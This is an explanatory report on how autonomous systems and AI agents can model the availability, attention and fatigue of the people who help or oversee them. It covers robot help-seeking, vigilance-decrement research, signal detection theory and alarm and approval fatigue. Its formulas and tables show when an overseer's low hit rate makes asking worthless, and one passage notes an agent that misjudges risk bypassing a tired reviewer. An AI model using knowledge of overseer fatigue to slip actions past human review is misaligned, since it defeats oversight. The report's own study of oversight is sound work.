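# Autonomous systems that model the reliability, fatigue and attention of their human helpers

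## Why a machine would model the people who help it

Autonomous systems often reach a point where they cannot or should not continue alone, so they ask a person. A delivery robot might ask which room it is outside, and a software agent built on a large language model might ask whether it may delete a folder. Researchers in robotics, machine learning, human factors (the study of people at work with machines) and, more recently, AI safety have studied how such systems should treat the people they ask. They start from the fact that people tire, lose attention, leave their desks and make mistakes, so the same question to the same person can be worth asking in the morning and useless by late afternoon. A system that can estimate how far it can rely on someone at a given moment can use the estimate to decide whether to ask, whom, when and how.

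In this report, a helper is any person whom an autonomous system asks for information, a decision or permission. An overseer is a helper whose job is to check the system and stop it when needed. A request is one occasion of asking, elsewhere called a query, prompt or escalation.

### A lost robot in an office building

CoBot, a mobile robot at Carnegie Mellon University, escorted visitors to their meetings. It worked out its position from WiFi signals and sometimes lost track of where it was, but it could ask the visitor to click on the right spot on a map. In *An Effective Personal Mobile Robot Agent Through Symbiotic Human-Robot Interaction*, Rosenthal, Biswas and Veloso (2010) sent it through a schedule of twelve meetings, a little over 800 metres in all, under several rules for when to ask. The rules used two signs of trouble, which were that the robot's position estimates scattered too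 widely or that they disagreed about which way to go next. With no help, it took 1,692 seconds. When it asked at either sign, it put 62 questions to its companion and took 2,015 seconds, because it spent so long standing still. When it asked only if both signs appeared together, it put 8 questions and took 1,653 seconds. A crowded corridor could easily erase the 39 seconds saved over no help, so the firmer result is that the 54 extra questions added 362 seconds. In a separate trial with five first-time visitors, four thought CoBot asked too often, and one of them would not use it again for that reason.

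CoBot always had a companion within reach, but a robot that travels alone has to find someone to help it. Rosenthal, Veloso and Dey (2011) studied this harder case in *Learning Accuracy and Availability of Humans Who Help Mobile Robots*. They gave a planner data they had collected on how often the occupants of 78 offices in their building were available. The planner weighed the helpers along a route as well as its length, and on a map of the building's north side it chose a longer route past more people who could help. A robot that gets lost on a short route stays lost if nobody is there or if the people there point to the wrong place on the map.

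### The oracle assumption

Most earlier designs did not need such data because they treated the helper as an oracle, a term from theoretical computer science and machine learning for a source that returns the correct answer whenever an algorithm queries it. In active learning, an algorithm picks the unlabelled examples from which it would learn most and asks an oracle to label them. *Proactive learning* (Donmez and Carbonell, 2008) identifies four parts of this assumption: the oracle is infallible, it is indefatigable (it always answers), there is only one of it, and its price never varies. Planners for robots were built on the same assumption, with an oracle available from anywhere in the building at a constant cost.

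The assumption that a human helper is always available and always right has persisted. In *Fail Fast, or Ask* (2025), a language model passes its hardest questions to a human expert, who is assumed to answer instantly and perfectly. That is a fair simplification for studying how well a model can spot its own errors, but it leaves open how the system would perform with an actual expert. Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Mixed-Initiative Dialog for Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation*, describe MICoBot, a household robot that shares chores with a person. It uses the conversation so far to re-estimate how willing its partner is to help, but still assumes that a willing partner will do the job flawlessly. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, finds that the designers of today's coding agents make both assumptions about the people who review the agents' work at approval gates.

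Such gates are now common. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives the example of OpenAI's Operator, an agent that asks its user to confirm actions with real-world consequences, requires the user to watch while it works on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some high-risk tasks. The first two protections work only to the extent that the user actually reads the requests and watches the agent.

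*Theory of Mind in Human-in-the-Loop* (Katt and Kaski, 2026) argues that an oracle is a poor model of a human helper even in rather trivial settings, since people may not know the answer or may be biased. *Modeling Human Helpfulness with Individual and Contextual Factors for Robot Planning* (Nanavati, Mavrogiannis and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in which 140 people did computer-maintenance jobs in a virtual office, most of them against the clock, while a mail robot occasionally asked to be led to a room. Participants led the robot to the right room in 29.3% of 1,260 requests, clicked "can't help" in 21.3%, ignored it in 45.3%, and gave wrong or accidental help in the remaining 4.1%. Most failures came from participants not trying to help; when they did try, they were right about seven times in eight. The participants were paid online workers who lost points for lateness, so the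 exact shares are specific to that game, though the paper cites earlier surveys and field trials in which similar proportions of people noticed a robot asking for help and walked on.

### Four ways for a helper to fall short

The everyday word "unreliable" combines four different properties of a helper. Competence is how well a person answers a given kind of question when rested and paying attention. Availability is the probability that the person answers at all. Attention is whether the person is focused on the current request, and it can change within seconds. Fatigue is the loss of performance that builds up over hours of work or many requests, and it takes rest to reverse. Reliability is the probability that an answer is right for a given kind of question at a given time. Competence, attention and fatigue together determine reliability, while availability is separate from it.

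The right remedy depends on why the robot cannot get help. If a person does not know the building, rest will not change that, so the robot should ask someone else. If nobody is in, it can wait or try another door. Someone on a phone call may be an excellent helper in five minutes, but someone at the end of a double shift needs fewer requests and then a replacement.

For their office robot, Rosenthal and colleagues defined two of the quantities exactly. Availability, α, is the probability of getting any answer, and accuracy, η, is the share of right answers among the answers given. A request therefore brings a right answer with probability αη, a wrong one with probability α(1 − η), and silence with probability 1 − α. If one neighbour has α = 0.7 and η = 0.5 and another has α = 0.4 and η = 0.9, their chances of giving a right answer are almost equal, at 0.35 and 0.36. But the first would give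 a wrong answer to 35 requests in a hundred, and the second to 4. The robot can detect silence and fall back on its own best guess, but it cannot tell a wrong answer from a right one. Accuracy in this scheme is one number per person, so the robot cannot use it to distinguish a bad afternoon from poor knowledge of the corridors.

Nanavati and colleagues' model separates a person's lasting willingness to help, which they call latent helpfulness, from two circumstances that change: how busy the person is and how often the robot has asked lately. Busy people helped less. Frequent requests made them less likely still to help, but made no significant difference when people were free. A robot that didn't separate the trait from the circumstances would take a refusal at a bad moment as a sign of the person's character, and would stop asking someone who is usually glad to help.

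An AI agent can at least as easily make the opposite mistake and take an inattentive helper for a reliable one. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes approval fatigue, in which users approve one prompt after another until they stop looking closely at what they approve. Such a user may be an expert and answers within a second, so a log of response rates would make them look like an ideal helper.

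### Estimating, asking, updating

A system that models its helpers works in a cycle. It forms an estimate of the person, decides whether a request is worthwhile, uses the answer, and revises the estimate based on what happened. Nanavati and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that meets several people in a corridor. The first has often helped, so the robot asks. The second habitually refuses, so the robot lets them walk past. The robot has hardly any data about the third, so it asks, partly to learn about them. Then it meets the first person again. It now rates them more highly because they helped earlier, but they are in a hurry, so it does not ask.

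A robot should weigh a helper's answer by how reliable the helper is. If the robot could equally well be in either of two corridors, and a helper who is right 70% of the time names the east one, the probability of east rises to 0.7. The same answer from a helper who is right half the time leaves it at 0.5. *HARPS* (2021), which simulated a robot that plans with the help of human observations, found a consistent result. With a helper at 50% accuracy, the robot did not make significantly more captures than with no helper. The study also varied the accuracy that the robot assumed, independently of the true accuracy. The assumed accuracy had no clearly significant effect by itself, though robots that underrated their helper did slightly better. A rough estimate may therefore be good enough for some purposes, at least where each answer is one piece of evidence among many.

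The system's model of its helpers is hard to update because the system seldom learns the correct answer. A lost robot that gets no reply cannot be sure which office it was at. Rosenthal and colleagues had the robot divide the missing reply among all the offices where it might have been, in proportion to the probability of each. They point out that a person who is always in is then counted as partly absent when a neighbour is out.

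Two kinds of model recur in this work. A Markov decision process (MDP) describes a series of decisions with uncertain outcomes. At each step, the system picks an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), part of the state is hidden, so the system relies on observations and the probabilities it assigns to each possible state. The hidden part can include facts about the helper. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) treats the operator's expertise, and whether help would currently be useful, as hidden.

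Their study is also some evidence that modelling the helper improves results. Twenty people supervised a four-legged robot exploring outdoors while checking its object labels as a secondary task. With alerts triggered by fixed rules, such as 12 seconds without movement, the robot sent 17.0 alerts per ten-minute session and explored 596 square metres on average. With a learned policy, it sent 10.7 alerts and explored 678 square metres. Some of the gain came from also training the policy to predict the robot's own progress, rather than from modelling the human. In simulations with novice helpers, predicting progress helped more. It raised the explored area from 199 to 216 square metres, while predicting whether help would be useful raised it to 204. With expert helpers, the two predictions were about equally valuable.

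### The value of asking

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a Microsoft program that read incoming email for signs that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. LookOut compared the expected utility of acting, doing nothing and asking. Doing nothing was best when the probability that the user wanted the service was low, acting was best when it was high, and asking was best in between. The thresholds between these options depended on the user's attention, because an unwanted calendar window is a greater nuisance to someone concentrating on other work. Horvitz's calculation does not account for the user giving a wrong answer. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) adds a way to account for such errors by comparing how often people and machines miss real failures and raise false alarms.

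Put together, the two ideas give a formula. Suppose a system is considering an action that is harmful with probability p, in which case it does harm H, and that otherwise brings a benefit B. The helper's hit rate, h, is the share of dangerous actions that the person catches. The false-alarm rate, f, is the share of harmless actions that the person wrongly stops. A request costs c in time and interruption. Stopping is worth 0, and acting alone is worth

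(1 − p)B − pH.

If the system asks, it gains B only when the action is harmless and the helper lets it through, and suffers H only when the action is dangerous and the helper misses it. Every other case ends in a stop. Asking is therefore worth

(1 − p)(1 − f)B − p(1 − h)H − c.

The value of asking is this amount minus the value of the better alternative, acting alone or stopping. An example with p = 0.02, B = 10, f = 0.02 and c = 1 compares an alert helper who catches 90% of dangerous actions with a tired one who catches 15%.

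| Harm H | Act alone | Stop | Ask, alert helper (h = 0.9) | Ask, tired helper (h = 0.15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.8 | 0 | 8.4 | 6.9 |
| 1,000 | −10.2 | 0 | 6.6 | −8.4 |

If the helper is alert, asking is the best choice in both rows. If the helper is tired, the best choice is to act alone at a harm of 100 and to stop at a harm of 1,000, where acting alone is the worst choice.

Asking beats acting alone when phH > (1 − p)fB + c, that is, when the harm the helper prevents outweighs the good work wrongly stopped plus the interruption. At H = 100, this takes a hit rate of about 0.60. At H = 1,000, the better alternative to asking is stopping, and asking beats it when the hit rate is above about 0.57. If the helper's hit rate falls below these similar thresholds, the machine should act alone in the first case and stop in the second, because with these figures acting unsupervised is worthwhile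 only when H is below 490. A helper's low reliability therefore doesn't by itself justify more machine autonomy. The off-switch game, a formal model of a robot that can act, switch itself off or leave the choice to a person, depends on the same three-way comparison.

A helper who approves everything has h = 0 and f = 0, so asking is worth the same as acting alone, minus c. This is a special case of the point in *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) that an answer cannot have positive information value unless it changes the system's beliefs, what it has authority to do, or the value of its next actions. Authority matters because a system may need permission for an action it already rates as safe. Language-model agents now use similar rules. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) had agents weigh the expected gain from a clarifying question against the mental effort it demands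 of the user, in tasks from flight booking to medical diagnosis. The rule matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives.

Real systems usually have more than three options. They can look for a second helper or delay the action until the first has rested, and at a harm of 1,000 either may be far better than abandoning the task. The formula also treats p as known, but the machine normally has to estimate it. If the machine estimates p at 0.002 when the true value is 0.02, an action with a harm of 1,000 appears to be worth about 8 instead of −10.2, and a machine following the formula would bypass the tired helper when it should stop.

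## How human attention and accuracy decline during work

The hit rates of 90% and 15% in the last example were invented. Real measurements of how far and how soon people's detection falls go back to the Second World War. Trained British radar observers patrolling over the Bay of Biscay noticed fewer of the blips that marked German submarines as their watch went on, and the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem.

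### Mackworth's clock

In Mackworth's laboratory version of the task, a 6-inch pointer moved around a plain white surface in equal steps, one per second, and occasionally skipped a step. Participants only had to report the skips. According to Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, there were 12 skips in 20 minutes, or about one in every hundred movements. Some participants watched for one hour, some for two, and others for two half-hours with a half-hour rest in between.

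Shalev calls the decline after the first half hour drastic. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in a US National Research Council report, describes a decline that sounds more modest. Accuracy fell by about 10 percent in the first 30 minutes, then more slowly for the rest of the two hours. Researchers call this decline in the detection of rare signals the vigilance decrement. They have since found it in many other tasks, where it is usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, with at least half of the loss in the first 15.

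The half-hour rest fully restored performance. In another version, participants watched the clock while waiting for a telephone call. Waiting made them worse overall, but when the call came after an hour, with a message to try harder, they improved sharply. A third group had a second display, on which an aircraft would enter a "danger zone" after an hour. The experimenters warned them to be on high alert then, but the warning had no effect. In *The vigilance decrement*, a history of the field, Klein and Feltmate (2025) class both the telephone call and the rest break as interruptions, and conclude that merely urging people to pay attention did nothing.

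### Signal detection theory

Suppose an overseer who used to catch 90% of an AI agent's dangerous actions now catches 70%. The overseer may have become worse at telling dangerous actions from harmless ones, or may only have become slower to call anything dangerous. Signal detection theory separates the two. It assumes that every item gives the person some amount of evidence of danger. Dangerous items give more on average, but the two ranges overlap, so the person has to set a threshold, called the criterion, and reports danger whenever the evidence exceeds it. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average evidence from dangerous items and from harmless ones, in standard deviations. If h is the hit rate, f the false-alarm rate, and z the function that turns a probability into a position on the standard bell curve, then

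d′ = z(h) − z(f) and c = −½[z(h) + z(f)],

where c is the position of the criterion. A c of zero means no leaning either way, and a positive c means that the person is reluctant to report danger.

If the hit rate falls from 0.90 to 0.70 while the false-alarm rate falls from 0.10 to 0.03, sensitivity (d′) drops only slightly, from 2.56 to 2.40, but the criterion (c) rises from 0 to 0.68. The change in criterion alone would lower the hit rate to about 0.73, so it accounts for nearly all of the loss. If the false-alarm rate had instead risen to 0.30, d′ would have dropped to 1.05 and the criterion would not have changed.

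A third possibility is that the overseer judges as well as ever when looking, but looks away 22% of the time and lets every action through during that time. The table compares the three cases with a fresh overseer. Its last two columns give the probability that an action is dangerous given the overseer's answer, assuming that 2% of all actions are dangerous.

| Overseer | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c | Danger if the answer is "dangerous" | Danger if the answer is "harmless" |
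|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 0.90 | 0.10 | 2.56 | 0 | 15.5% | 0.23% |
| More reluctant to report | 0.70 | 0.03 | 2.40 | 0.68 | 32% | 0.63% |
| Worse at telling them apart | 0.70 | 0.30 | 1.05 | 0 | 4.5% | 0.87% |
| Looking away 22% of the time | 0.70 | 0.08 | 1.94 | 0.45 | 15.5% | 0.66% |

A system that tracked only the hit rate could not distinguish the last three overseers, but it should treat them differently. An objection from the reluctant overseer is worth twice as much as one from a fresh overseer, while an objection from the overseer who can no longer tell the items apart is worth very little. With the benefit of 10 per harmless action used earlier, that overseer's false alarms waste 2.94 per request, compared with 0.29 for the reluctant overseer's. The remedies also differ. The reluctant overseer may only need a reminder of the harm a missed danger does, or a way to answer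 "not sure". The overseer who can't tell the items apart needs rest, a clearer display or a replacement, and the one who keeps looking away may only need an interruption.

Looking away is easy to misdiagnose because it appears in the table as lower sensitivity and greater reluctance, although neither has changed in the overseer. Klein and Feltmate trace this warning back to 1963, and it is relevant to most of the evidence since.

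### Sixty years of disagreement about sensitivity

Two of the first papers to apply the theory to long watches came out that year and contradicted each other. Broadbent and Gregory attributed the effect of time to a stricter criterion. Jane Mackworth and Taylor found that d′ itself fell over time as participants watched for a brief pause in a steadily moving clock hand.

To reconcile such results, Parasuraman proposed in 1979 that sensitivity falls only when items come fast and the person must compare each one with a standard held in memory. He tested this with sounds played at 15 or 30 a minute. In one task, the signal was a tone inside a burst of noise, which the listener could recognise on its own. In the other, every sound was a tone and the signal was a slightly louder one, so the listener had to remember how loud the usual tone was. Hits and false alarms declined in all four combinations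 of task and rate, but sensitivity (d′) declined only when the listener had to compare tones from memory at the fast rate.

A 1995 meta-analysis by See and colleagues contradicted this result. It pooled 138 experimental conditions from 1980 to 1992 and found an average standardised fall in sensitivity of 0.71. The fall was larger, at 0.91, in seven conditions with slow presentation and no comparison from memory, where Parasuraman's scheme predicts no fall.

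Thomson, Besner and Smilek argued in 2016 that much of this loss might be an artefact. People make almost no false alarms in most vigilance tasks. If they become more reluctant to report a target (a shift in criterion), hits fall but false alarms can't measurably fall, since with a hundred harmless items, false-alarm rates of 0.2% and 0.02% will both usually appear as zero. Calculated sensitivity then falls even if actual sensitivity hasn't changed. In their experiment, people looked for the names of four-legged animals among other words. For one group, the other words included a few animals without four legs, which drew more false alarms. Sensitivity appeared to fall when calculated over all the words. When the experimenters compared the targets with only the similar animals, the shift in criterion remained but the loss of sensitivity disappeared.

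Fraulini and colleagues (2017), in *A critical examination of research theoretical underpinnings*, replied that this experiment was not a suitable test of changes in sensitivity and bias. Klein and Feltmate agree with them that Thomson and colleagues left out much of the literature, but accept that the artefact is real and want the older comparisons between kinds of task repeated with methods that avoid it.

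One such method is to vary the signal's strength and plot the proportion of "signal" answers against it, which gives an S-shaped psychometric curve. A stricter criterion moves the curve sideways, while poorer sensitivity makes it less steep. Lapses of attention lower its top, because an inattentive person misses even obvious signals. *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement* (McCarley and Yamani, 2021) compared the curves of 99 young adults in the first and last blocks of a visual monitoring task and found evidence for all three changes.

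Later studies have given little support to the loss of sensitivity. *A hierarchical Bayesian analysis of psychometric curve changes in a vigilance task* (Gyles, Yusuke and McCarley, 2021), an online replication, compared the first and last four minutes of the task. It found decisive evidence for more lapses and strong evidence for a stricter criterion, but only "anecdotal" evidence, the weakest grade on the scale used, for lower sensitivity. *Bias and Lapses Control Vigilance Decrement but Not Sensitivity, Again* (Inman, Sato and colleagues, 2023), a preregistered replication, also attributed most of the decrement to bias and lapses. McCarley has now dropped sensitivity loss from the three mechanisms. *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement* (McCarley, Gyles and colleagues, 2026), which also measured how people guess during lapses, found changes in bias, lapses and guessing but none in sensitivity.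 *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement* (Skinner, Cook and colleagues, 2026), by a separate group using a different task, also found no decline in sensitivity.

After an hour of watching, people can probably still recognise danger when they look at it, but they probably look less steadily and are less ready to report it. Most of the experiments behind this view used simple visual displays, and a fast task with a heavy load on memory could still reduce the ability to tell danger from harmless events. The changes may also be small. *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes* describes a monitoring task that required thought rather than keen eyesight. Over time, participants lapsed more and were less inclined to guess "signal", but their judgements while attending became more consistent, which partly offset the other changes.

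### Rival explanations

Psychologists also disagree about what causes a watcher's bias and lapses. According to the oldest theory still widely used, attention draws on a limited resource that sustained effort depletes. The best evidence for this theory is the effect of the task's pace. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that people detect fewer signals when the harmless events between them come faster, even if the proportion of signals stays the same. People also do worse when the events come at irregular intervals, which leave them no predictable moments of rest.

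A simple depletion theory does not easily explain the effect of Mackworth's telephone call or recent experiments on motivation. An encouraging message should not restore a depleted resource. *Advances in vigilance research* (Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek, 2026) describes work by Drody and colleagues and by Schwartzman and colleagues in which greater motivation and interest reduced both the drift of attention to other thoughts or media and the decline in performance. These results fit theories in which the watcher still has the capacity to pay attention but directs it elsewhere. In one version, control over attention weakens and the mind wanders. In another, the person keeps weighing the task against other things to think about and gradually comes to favor those.

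Making a monitoring task busier helps only sometimes, which suggests that boredom isn't the only reason detection declines over time. Adams and his colleagues gave people displays with 6 to 36 places where a signal could appear, and found little or no decline in detection over several hours, though participants missed many signals throughout. But when Jerison had people monitor three displays at once, the decline was worse and began with the first signal. Making a reviewer's job more demanding is therefore an unreliable way to prevent inattention.

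Another theory explains the stricter criterion without fatigue. People new to a task expect more signals than there are, and as they learn how rare signals are, they report fewer. Klein and Feltmate cite an analysis of 30 published studies that strongly supported this theory. If it is right, an overseer will become more reluctant to object simply by learning that an agent is well behaved. That is partly reasonable, but it makes the overseer more likely to miss the rare exception. Practice with frequent signals seems to help somewhat, because people who train that way continue to detect more signals even after they become rare.

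Lupiáñez and colleagues expect that none of these theories will explain the decline on its own, and Broadbent had said much the same by 1971. A system that models its helpers can probably work without a single theory, provided it does not assume that every decline is tiredness that rest will cure.

### Sleep loss and the time of day

Sleep loss, unlike time on task, affects people from the start of a session. The standard test for it, the psychomotor vigilance task, has a person press a key as soon as a timer starts running, and counts the responses slower than half a second. Klein and Feltmate note that the test can detect partial as well as total sleep loss in as little as three minutes, which leaves hardly any time for an ordinary vigilance decrement to develop. Alshabibi found in *Factors Causing Variability When Reading Mammograms* (2022) that less experienced radiologists who had slept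 less than six hours scored lower on a combined measure of accuracy in mammogram-reading tests than those who had slept longer.

Time of day has its own effects, but the commonly quoted figures need careful interpretation. The best known come from a study of 197 radiologists by Alshabibi's group at the University of Sydney. Specificity, the share of cancer-free cases that a reader correctly clears, was 82.74% between 8 and 10 in the morning and 71.70% between 10 and noon. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites both figures, alongside research on fatigue, as an example of performance shifting over time.

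The study's design does not support that interpretation. Diagnostic Imaging's *Reading Mammograms?* (2020) reports that the radiologists were attending conference workshops between 2013 and 2017, and each read a test set of 60 cases, 20 of them abnormal, in a two-hour slot. The study therefore compared different people at different hours rather than following the same people from early to late morning. Specificity returned to 81.39% between 2 and 4 p.m. and fell again to 73.95% between 4 and 6 p.m., which does not fit steadily growing tiredness. The investigators ruled out fatigue as an explanation because a workshop is very different from an eight-hour working day.

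The late-morning readers also did not miss significantly more cancers than the early-morning readers. If anything, they located slightly more, but they wrongly flagged four or five more of the 40 normal cases. They seem to have used a looser criterion for calling a case abnormal, whereas people usually become stricter during a long watch. The readers also knew they were taking a test, and a third of its cases were abnormal, while in real screening about one woman in a hundred has cancer.

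Other studies of the time of day disagree. *Time of day does not affect radiologists' accuracy in Breast lesion Detection* found no significant effect. *Time-of-day effects on mammographic film reading performance*, by Cowley and Gale, used a British self-assessment scheme and found no daily rhythm, but it did find a decline after 70 or 80 minutes of reading. RSNA's *Radiologist Fatigue, Experience Affect Breast Imaging Call Backs* describes a study by Bernstein and colleagues that used clinical records of almost 100,000 mammograms. With a newer three-dimensional type of image, the odds that a radiologist would call a woman back for more tests rose with every hour of the day. According to AuntMinnie's *Time of day may increase odds of DBT recalls*, the researchers suspected that junior radiologists were making up for fatigue by recalling more women, including more who did not need more tests.

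### Experts in their own workplaces

In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) found no vigilance decrement among 360 specialists reading the mammograms of more than a million women in the English screening programme. They counted how many cases a specialist had read since the last break of at least 20 minutes, and followed the women for three years to find the cancers that screening had missed. The share of cancers detected did not change significantly over as many as 200 cases, which take more than two hours at the usual pace. Over the same number of cases, the average time per case fell from 73.7 to 55.1 seconds, and the share of women recalled for further tests fell from 4.66% to 3.24%, with fewer false alarms.

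In signal detection terms, d′ stayed level and the criterion became stricter, much as in the recent laboratory work. The stricter criterion did little harm here, perhaps because the specialists began by recalling so many women that the first ones they stopped recalling had only faint signs of disease. *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance* (Backmann, Larsen and colleagues, 2021) examined 2.9 million readings in Norway and found a similar shift with a worse result. Over the first hundred cases of a batch, false alarms fell by 19% and cancers detected fell by 5%. The harm done by a stricter criterion can thus vary between workplaces, depending on how strict the criterion was at the start.

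The English data are observational, since specialists chose how long to keep reading, but Taylor-Phillips and colleagues ruled out two obvious alternative explanations for the trend. The order of the cases cannot explain it, because two specialists in the underlying trial read the same batch in opposite orders, and both sped up and recalled fewer women as they went. A tendency for quick readers to work longer cannot explain it either, because the pattern appeared in sessions of every length.

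Reading mammograms differs from watching Mackworth's clock in ways that probably matter. The image stays on the screen until the reader is done with it, and the reader chooses when to rest. The same paper reviews the few other studies of people doing their real jobs, which had mixed results. A wartime report found that performance declined after 30 minutes among radar operators searching for submarines and after 45 minutes among those searching for aircraft. A later study mixed simulated signals into the live air-traffic data of 16 radar operators and found no decline. At an international airport, 22 baggage screeners who controlled their own timing showed little sign of decline at low and medium workloads but did decline at high workloads. An overseer who can take as long as needed to review each of an agent's proposals is closer to the mammogram reader, while someone watching a live feed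 from several robots is closer to the radar operator.

### Breaks and differences between people

Short rests can help people stay attentive. In an early experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, people watched a clock-like dial while also pressing a button whenever a light flashed. Without interruptions, they detected fewer signals and responded to the light more slowly as time went on. A 30-second interruption every five minutes greatly reduced both effects. People detected the most signals on the dial and made the fewest false reports when they were responding quickly to the light. Mackworth found that shorter periods of work and feedback on performance also helped, as did amphetamine for a while, according to Noyes.

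Breaks also reset the criterion, which is not always useful. The English mammogram readers recalled about 5% of women at the start of a day and 4.7% just after a break of 20 minutes or more, and the rate fell gradually after each. The share of cancers detected hardly changed, so the higher recall rate after a break mainly added false alarms. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues therefore recommend uninterrupted sessions whose length the reader chooses, which is nearly the opposite of what Mackworth advised after his clock experiments.

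People start with different levels of accuracy, which change at different speeds. Teichner (1972) compared 37 studies that used simple signals and found that later detection depended mainly on the kind of signal and on how well people detected it at first. Measuring a helper's accuracy while they are fresh is therefore quite useful for predicting their later accuracy, but the result may not apply to other tasks. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that people who do well at monitoring sounds often do no better than others at monitoring visual signals, unless the two tasks require the same kind of judgement.

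Experience can affect whether performance rises or falls during a session. In a small study by Alshabibi, ten radiologists read a test set without a break. The experienced ones detected more cancers in the last series of cases than earlier, and the less experienced ones detected fewer. Mou and colleagues looked for declines in individual annotators' accuracy in CIFAR-10H, a public collection of labels that people gave to small pictures of things like cats and lorries. They found nine annotators who had passed the attention checks but whose accuracy dropped by more than ten percentage points between the first and second halves of a session.

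## How repeated alarms and approval requests change people's responses

Mackworth's observers had to notice every signal themselves. In many workplaces today, a machine keeps watch and alerts a person when something looks wrong. This removes the long wait for a rare signal, but most alerts don't indicate a real problem, and people who learn this start to respond slowly, carelessly or not at all. Hospital staff call this alarm fatigue, and its counterpart in users of AI agents is approval fatigue.

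### Why most alarms are false

Suppose 1% of events are dangerous, and a detector catches 95% of the dangerous ones but also sounds for 10% of the harmless ones. Out of 10,000 events, 100 are dangerous, and the detector sounds for 95 of them. It also sounds for 990 of the 9,900 harmless events. Only 95 of its 1,085 alarms, or about 9%, are real.

Statisticians call this share the positive predictive value. If p is the share of events that are dangerous, h the hit rate and f the false-alarm rate, it equals

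ph / [ph + (1 − p)f].

The table gives its value for a detector with a hit rate of 95%.

| Share of events that are dangerous | f = 10% | f = 1% | f = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 51% | 91% | 99% |
| 1% | 8.8% | 49% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 8.7% | 49% |

If the detector in the example caught every danger, the share of its alarms that are real would rise only from 8.8% to 9.2%. Reducing false alarms would raise that share much more, but a designer who does this by raising the threshold at which the detector sounds will also catch fewer dangers. Under the signal detection model of the previous section, if the threshold were high enough to make half of this detector's alarms real, the detector would catch only about 68% of the dangers.

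Designers usually worry more about missing a danger than about raising a false alarm, so they set the alarm threshold low. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, point out that the share of alarms that are false rises further because real hazards are rare. They also cite Sorkin and Woods's 1985 finding that a person with a detector can outperform a person alone only if the detector's false-alarm rate is fairly low.

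### Crying wolf

People increasingly disregard an alarm that is often false. Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect, after work by the psychologist Breznitz in the early 1980s. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, measured how closely people's response rates follow an alarm's reliability. Students worked on a computer task while alarms interrupted them, and 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the share of true alarms, so when half the alarms were true, they answered roughly half of them. The other 10% answered either all of the alarms or none. The urgency of the alarm and the difficulty of the main task also changed response rates modestly.

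Matching is a poor strategy if the alarms all look alike. Suppose 75% of them are true, and answering a false one is as bad as ignoring a true one. Someone who answers every alarm makes the right choice 75% of the time, but someone who answers a random three-quarters of them does so only 62.5% of the time. The loss is much greater with the detector in the first example. A person who matched its record would answer about 9 alarms in 100 without knowing which were real, so the person and the detector together would catch about 8% of the dangers, though the detector flags 95% of them.

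If nothing distinguishes one alarm from another, the best policy is to answer all of them or none. When 8.8% of alarms are real, checking every alarm is worthwhile if answering a real one prevents a loss more than about 11 times as great as the burden of a check. The loss from a cardiac arrest or a deleted database easily exceeds that threshold. Outside the laboratory, people often have other information about the situation, so a low response rate may reflect a sensible attempt to pick out the alarms that matter. The main question about the hospital evidence is how well people do this.

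### Compliance and reliance

A detector also influences people when it is silent. In *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler define compliance as the tendency to act when an alert appears, and reliance as the tendency not to act when none appears. In principle, compliance should depend on how often alarms are right, and reliance on how often silence is right. In the first example, only 5 of the 8,915 events that raise no alarm are dangerous. A person is therefore right to relax while the detector is silent, but will then almost certainly miss those five.

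When an agent requests approval, compliance means stopping to examine the action, so a person who clicks "approve" without reading has not complied. Reliance means leaving the agent alone while it is not asking for approval.

If the two responses were fully separate, false alarms would make people slower to act on an alarm, and misses would make them watch the underlying data more closely, at the expense of their other work. Some experiments fit this pattern. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues had pilots fly a simulated drone and search for ground targets while monitoring the aircraft's systems. One group monitored the systems unaided, and another had an aid that was always right. The other two groups had aids that were right 60% of the time, with errors that were mostly false alerts in one group and mostly misses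 in the other. The researchers tracked where the pilots looked, and the results were consistent with two separate responses.

Other experiments, reported by Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, suggest that false alarms are worse than misses. Misses reduced only reliance, while false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance, perhaps because people noticed the false alarms and concluded that the whole device was bad. Other researchers have found that each kind of error reduces both responses, though by different amounts. An agent that asks too often may therefore cause its user to stop reading the requests and, if the user still cares about the outcome, to stop trusting the agent to work unwatched.

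### Alarms in hospitals

In 2010, a patient at an American hospital had a cardiac arrest and died. The patient's monitor had sounded several low-heart-rate alarms beforehand, but nobody working on the unit recalled hearing them. Federal investigators named alarm fatigue as a contributing cause.

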